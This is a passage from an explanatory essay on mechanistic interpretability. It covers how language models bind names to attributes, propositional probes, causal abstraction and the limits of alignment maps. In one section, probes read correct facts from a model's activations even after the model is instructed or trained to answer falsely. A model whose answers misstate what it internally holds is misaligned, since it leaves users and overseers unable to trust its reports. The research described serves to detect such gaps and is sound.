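If the transferred activations mean "second pair", the model should now answer Peru. If they mean "Greg's country", it should answer Italy, because that is where Greg lives in the receiving text. If they point to Japan, it should answer Japan, and if they have no effect, it should still answer Chile. (The model might also answer Japan because the transferred activations already contain the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a further test to rule this out.)

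In a list of 20 groups of items, position determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms became more important. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from a group near the one the positional mechanism predicted. The positional signal seems to blur in long lists, which fits the earlier finding that the model confuses tags that are close together.

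Questions such as "Who lives in Peru?" show why the model needs the reflexive mechanism. The name "Anna" comes before "Peru", and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the activations at "Anna" can't contain anything about Peru. The model therefore can't find Anna by searching for a name marked with Peru, and must first get a pointer to Anna from somewhere later in the text.

A formula that combines all three mechanisms predicted the model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of these models on all ten tasks. The pattern therefore isn't limited to one model, but there is less evidence that it holds across tasks than across models. The pattern also means that the positional signal alone isn't enough to read a binding reliably, at least in the middle of a long list.

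### A grid of people and relations

One tag per pair is not enough when the text states several facts about each person. Suppose Greg was born in Chile and lives in Italy, while Anna was born in Japan and lives in Peru. Both Japan and Peru belong to Anna, so the model also has to record how. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that it uses a grid:

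| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Greg | Chile | Italy |
| Person 2: Anna | Japan | Peru |

A linear method was trained to predict the row and column numbers from the activations at each country. For Llama 3 8B, two to five directions in activation space were enough for a nearly perfect fit, and the fit failed when the labels were shuffled. Plotted along the two main directions, the activations formed a grid.

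To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked it questions of the form "Greg is to Italy as Anna is to what?" They propose that the model takes the column from Italy and the row from Anna, then looks up the country in that cell. If so, moving the activations at "Italy" one column over should change the answer to a country from the next relation. In all five subject areas they tested, such shifts lowered the model's score for the original answer and raised its score for the expected one. Disturbing the activations along the grid directions sharply reduced accuracy, while equally strong disturbances along random directions had little effect.

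These results show that the grid influences the answers. But a change in scores is weaker evidence than the exchanged answers in the earlier experiment, because a score can rise without becoming the highest. Dai and colleagues also avoided direct questions such as "Where does Anna live now?", since a model can answer those by matching the wording of the text. The model can therefore use the grid to answer, but it may usually answer another way.

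The rows and columns follow the order in which the text introduces people and relations, so if Anna came first, she would be in row 1. As with the real-number code for infinite interpretations, a reader needs the numbering to decode the activations, but here the numbering differs from text to text. The grid needs cells only for facts stated in the text, so its size doesn't depend on how many people and countries the model could name.

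### What makes such mechanisms emerge

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when training produces these codes, which nobody designed. A typical problem gives an example such as "cat dog dog", followed by the incomplete "sun pen". The example has the pattern ABB, so the correct completion is "pen". If the example were "cat dog cat" (ABA), the correct completion would be "sun".

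Li and Webb intervened on the network's activations at the third word of the example. They averaged these activations over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples, then subtracted one average and added the other. If the network represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should change to the one the other pattern requires. They call the share of cases in which this happens the flip rate.

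| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 examples or more | 100% |
| 100 different words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 different words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 different words or more | close to 100% |
| No word tied to a role | 98% |
| Every word always A or always B | near 0% |

The networks in the last row had almost perfect accuracy on new problems of the kind they were trained on, but they could achieve this by learning which words were A's and which were B's. Their test accuracy did not show what they had learned, as with the graph networks that had high accuracy but no sound rules. Networks trained this way with a small vocabulary failed when the words swapped roles.

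Architecture mattered much less. Three transformers, each missing a feature that seems useful for handling symbols, still had average flip rates of about 90% to 100%. Even simple feed-forward networks without attention developed the same signatures. On a second task, which required binding objects to attributes, varied data again encouraged binding tags like those Feng and Steinhardt found.

The explanation may not fully apply to large language models. Earlier work found that those models complete such patterns with special attention heads, whereas Li and Webb's transformers used a rotation of the activations as the final step. A low flip rate also shows only that this intervention failed. But the results do support a simple account of why a network would separate a role from its filler, which is that memorising fillers stops working when the data contain enough different ones.

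### From tags to propositions

If names, countries and bindings each have a readable code, one can assemble propositions from them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this for a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their method has four steps:

1. For each name and each country, compute the average activations when it occurs, and subtract the average for all names or all countries. The result is a direction for Greg, one for Italy and so on.
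2. At every token, find the name and the country whose directions have the largest dot product with the activations. If the value is below a threshold, report nothing.
3. For each country found, calculate how strongly its activations are bound to those of each name.
4. Output the country with the best-matching name, for example LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The third step requires a measure of binding. To find one, Feng and colleagues took a text with two facts and moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which country belonged to whom. They then shifted a name's activations in one direction and a country's in another, and recorded whether the correct answer became more likely. This happens only if the two directions match as tags. A matrix of second derivatives summarises the effect for all pairs of directions, and its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120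 dimensions, were enough. If uᵢ is one of these directions and σᵢ its strength, the binding score of two tokens with activations z and z′ is

d(z, z′) = Σᵢ σᵢ² (uᵢ · z)(uᵢ · z′).

An earlier study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), tested complete propositions. For a text about beakers, its probe turned each candidate, such as "the second beaker has" a certain amount and colour, into a sentence and chose the one that best fitted the activations where the text introduced the beaker. Building propositions from parts requires far fewer directions than there are propositions. The 2024 vocabulary has 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which gives 131 directions. Combined with the binding score, they cover 60 × (16 + 41 + 14) = 4,260 ground atoms. Because each name can be paired with every attribute, the number of atoms grows much faster than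 the number of directions as the vocabulary expands.

### How accurate the probes are

Each test text described where two people live, what they like to eat and what they do, six facts in all. Feng and colleagues built the probes from texts with fixed wording and tested them on new texts of that kind, on short stories with the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model itself about each fact. Overlap is the number of facts that appear in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either.

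| Text | Probes, all six facts right | Model's answers, all six right | Probes, overlap | Model's answers, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| English stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

A single wrong food makes the list of six incorrect, so the probes could have an overlap of 0.90 on stories but recover only 55% of them completely.

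Much of the loss came from the detectors for words, not from the binding score. In Spanish, the food detector found exactly the right foods in only 58% of the stories, and the detectors for names, countries and occupations were right in 92%, 88% and 74%. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 35% of the stories, not far above the 26% that the whole method achieved. The method still needed the binding score. With 50 random directions in its place, it got all six facts right in 0% of the texts, and the overlap fell to about a third. Assigning each attribute to one of the two people at random would give roughly the same overlap, since about three of the six facts would be right, and the predicted and correct lists would then share three of their nine different facts.

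The probes were most useful when the model's answers were unreliable. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers were completely right for 7% of the texts with fixed wording, but the probes recovered 98%. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. None of its answers then matched the correct list. The probes' results had an overlap of 0.68 with that list, though they got all six facts right in only 9% of the stories. The activations evidently still contained information that was missing from the outputs. But the activations weren't perfectly faithful, because gender stereotypes affected the binding as well as the answers.

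With three people in the text, the score no longer clearly distinguished the second from the third. The closed vocabulary is a more basic limit, because a name without a direction can't appear in the output. The method also doesn't detect relations; it outputs LivesIn because Italy is a country and WorksAs because "nurse" is an occupation. "Greg has never lived in Italy" would presumably produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy) too, since none of the four steps detects negation. The method therefore doesn't yet solve Chalmers's problem with "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Chalmers calls the method suggestive, but "highly regimented and far from open-ended".

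### Beyond single facts

The probes output only ground facts about named people, so they cannot output a statement such as "everyone in the office lives in Peru", which has no name to bind to Peru. The method would also have trouble with "Greg and Anna both live in Peru", because it assigns each mention of a country to one person. The tests never included this case, because no two people in a text shared a country.

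Feng and Steinhardt's main task tests nested terms indirectly. A person lives in "the capital city of France", or capital(france) in logical notation, and the model has to answer "Paris". Exchanging tags changed the answer to the other person's capital, so the model could apply the function to whichever country the tag selected. But the term has a depth of only one, and the model had learned the capitals beforehand. The result doesn't show that tags could handle s(s(s(0))), where the parts of the term need bindings of their own.

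*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives some evidence about how language models represent facts that hold only within a belief or a fiction. The study used texts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, a dream or someone's belief. In three small language models, it found a group of at most four directions that controls which colour the model reports. Directions trained on one kind of context also worked for the others, with transfer scores of 0.71 to 0.89, well above those of random directions. Combining two contexts produced a new tag, which is a limited form of nesting. The results also bear on attitudes, since the model marks a colour as something that a character believes. But it marks beliefs much as it marks paintings, and these are the characters' attitudes, not goals or beliefs of the model itself.

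Steele and colleagues also gave the model a rule that assigned objects to recipients by colour. They could change the recipient the model inferred separately from the colour it reported. This shows that the model can use information about an object in an inference, but not where it represents the rule. Li and Webb came closer to finding a rule with variables. Their intervention exchanged "the third item equals the first" for "the third item equals the second", whatever the items were. Their networks learned at most ten such patterns, a much narrower task than representing an arbitrary logic program.

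These models also may not hold all the current facts in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 70B on texts in which objects move between seven boxes, and did not find a consistent record of all the boxes in the activations at the final token. The model may work out the contents of a box when a question requires it. If so, it does not satisfy the infinity argument's premise that the activations at one moment must represent a complete interpretation.

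Facts that a model learned in training, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, are stored in the weights, so studying them requires other methods. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers located the relevant layer and changed it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The model then also recommended flying to Rome to see it. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had not changed a proposition that the model could use in both directions. This result would presumably not have surprised Ramsey and colleagues.

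### Why decoding isn't enough

A probe can succeed even if the network never uses what the probe decodes. The activations may contain a fact only because it correlates with something else, or the probe may be computing the answer itself. Suppose the activations merely preserved the words of the text in order. A powerful enough classifier could still compute LivesIn(Anna, Peru) from those words, but its success would show only that the text contains this information.

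Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, make the question precise by asking whether a network represents the hidden variables of a known causal model that generated its training text. They trained language models on descriptions of movements through a grid, where they knew the whole process, and found strong evidence that the models represented such variables. The same argument is harder to make for ordinary text, because nobody knows the whole process that generated it.

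Chalmers draws a related distinction between information and use. A state carries information about Peru if it occurs when Peru is relevant, and the network uses the state as a representation of Peru if changing it has the right effects on later processing. In a well-known example, researchers probed a network trained on the board game Othello to find the activations for a black piece on a certain square, and changed them to those for a white piece. The network's next moves suited the changed board.

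### Aligning a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from one fact to a whole algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a way of avoiding "just-so" stories about how networks work. Researchers write the proposed algorithm as a graph of variables and specify which part of the network holds each variable. In the basic test, called an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs and copy the activations for one variable from one run into the other. They then make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the results. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree.

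If the code is distributed, no separate group of units holds the variable, so we have to transform the activations before copying it. In the earlier example, two units have activations p − q and p + q. If p is true and q is false in the first run, the activations are (1, 1). If the reverse holds in the second run, they are (−1, 1). We want to copy only p from the second run into the first. Copying the first unit's activation gives (−1, 1), which changes both propositions. If we first transform both runs to (p, q), we get (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first entry then gives (0, 0), and transforming back gives activations of (0, 0), the correct code for two false propositions.

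The transformation, called an alignment map, must be reversible. *Distributed alignment search* trains a linear one while keeping the network fixed. It searches for directions along which copying activations has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

### The trouble with unrestricted maps

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has some activations that lead to it.

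The rough reason is that if every text produces a different pattern of activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify the text from its pattern, compute where Anna lives, and put the answer in a separate coordinate. When we change that coordinate, the reverse map only has to select a pattern that makes the rest of the network produce the required output, so all the reasoning happens in the map. Odense and d'Avila Garcez's definition of a neural encoding had the same problem, because an unrestricted encoding function could contain the entire knowledge base.

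Sutter and colleagues also showed this problem in experiments. In one task, a language model has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy. The complexity of the map therefore seems to provide information that accuracy alone doesn't, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

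They agree that the theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, so it doesn't cover the binding experiments with tags or the work by Steele and colleagues, which use linear methods. But there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, so when a linear search fails to find a concept, the network may still encode it in another form.

A linear map can also overfit its test. Feng and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find directions that exchange the bindings of two people. On texts with three people, these directions did not exchange the bindings of the second and third. Propositional probes that used them recovered all six facts from none of the texts with fixed wording, while probes that used directions found from second derivatives recovered all six from 97%. Both methods are linear and had passed an intervention test on two people, but only the second-derivative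 method found directions that worked in the other tests.

Success on new cases is therefore stronger evidence than high accuracy on the original task. Feng and Steinhardt transferred tags between tasks, and Feng and colleagues tested their binding directions on names and countries that they had not used to find them. Steele and colleagues use a similar argument to answer Sutter's objection directly. They use a linear map and compare it with random directions, and they also point out that there would be no reason to expect directions trained on paintings to work for beliefs if they merely fitted the training examples. This is a good reply to the objection that the map, rather than the network, produces the result, although it can't prove that the algorithm is the only one that fits.

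Even a successful linear map may split a representation into different parts from those the network uses. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained single attention heads on data generated from two known variables. When a head had enough dimensions, their method found the right number of directions for each variable, and changing the activations along them redirected the head's attention. But the head had split each variable into independent components. With too few dimensions, it stored the variables in superposition, and the method no longer separated them properly. They then used the method to find binding features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Researchers define the contrast the method looks for, so it can confirm that a model distinguishes Anna's country from Greg's without showing that "Anna's country"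 is a unit the model uses.
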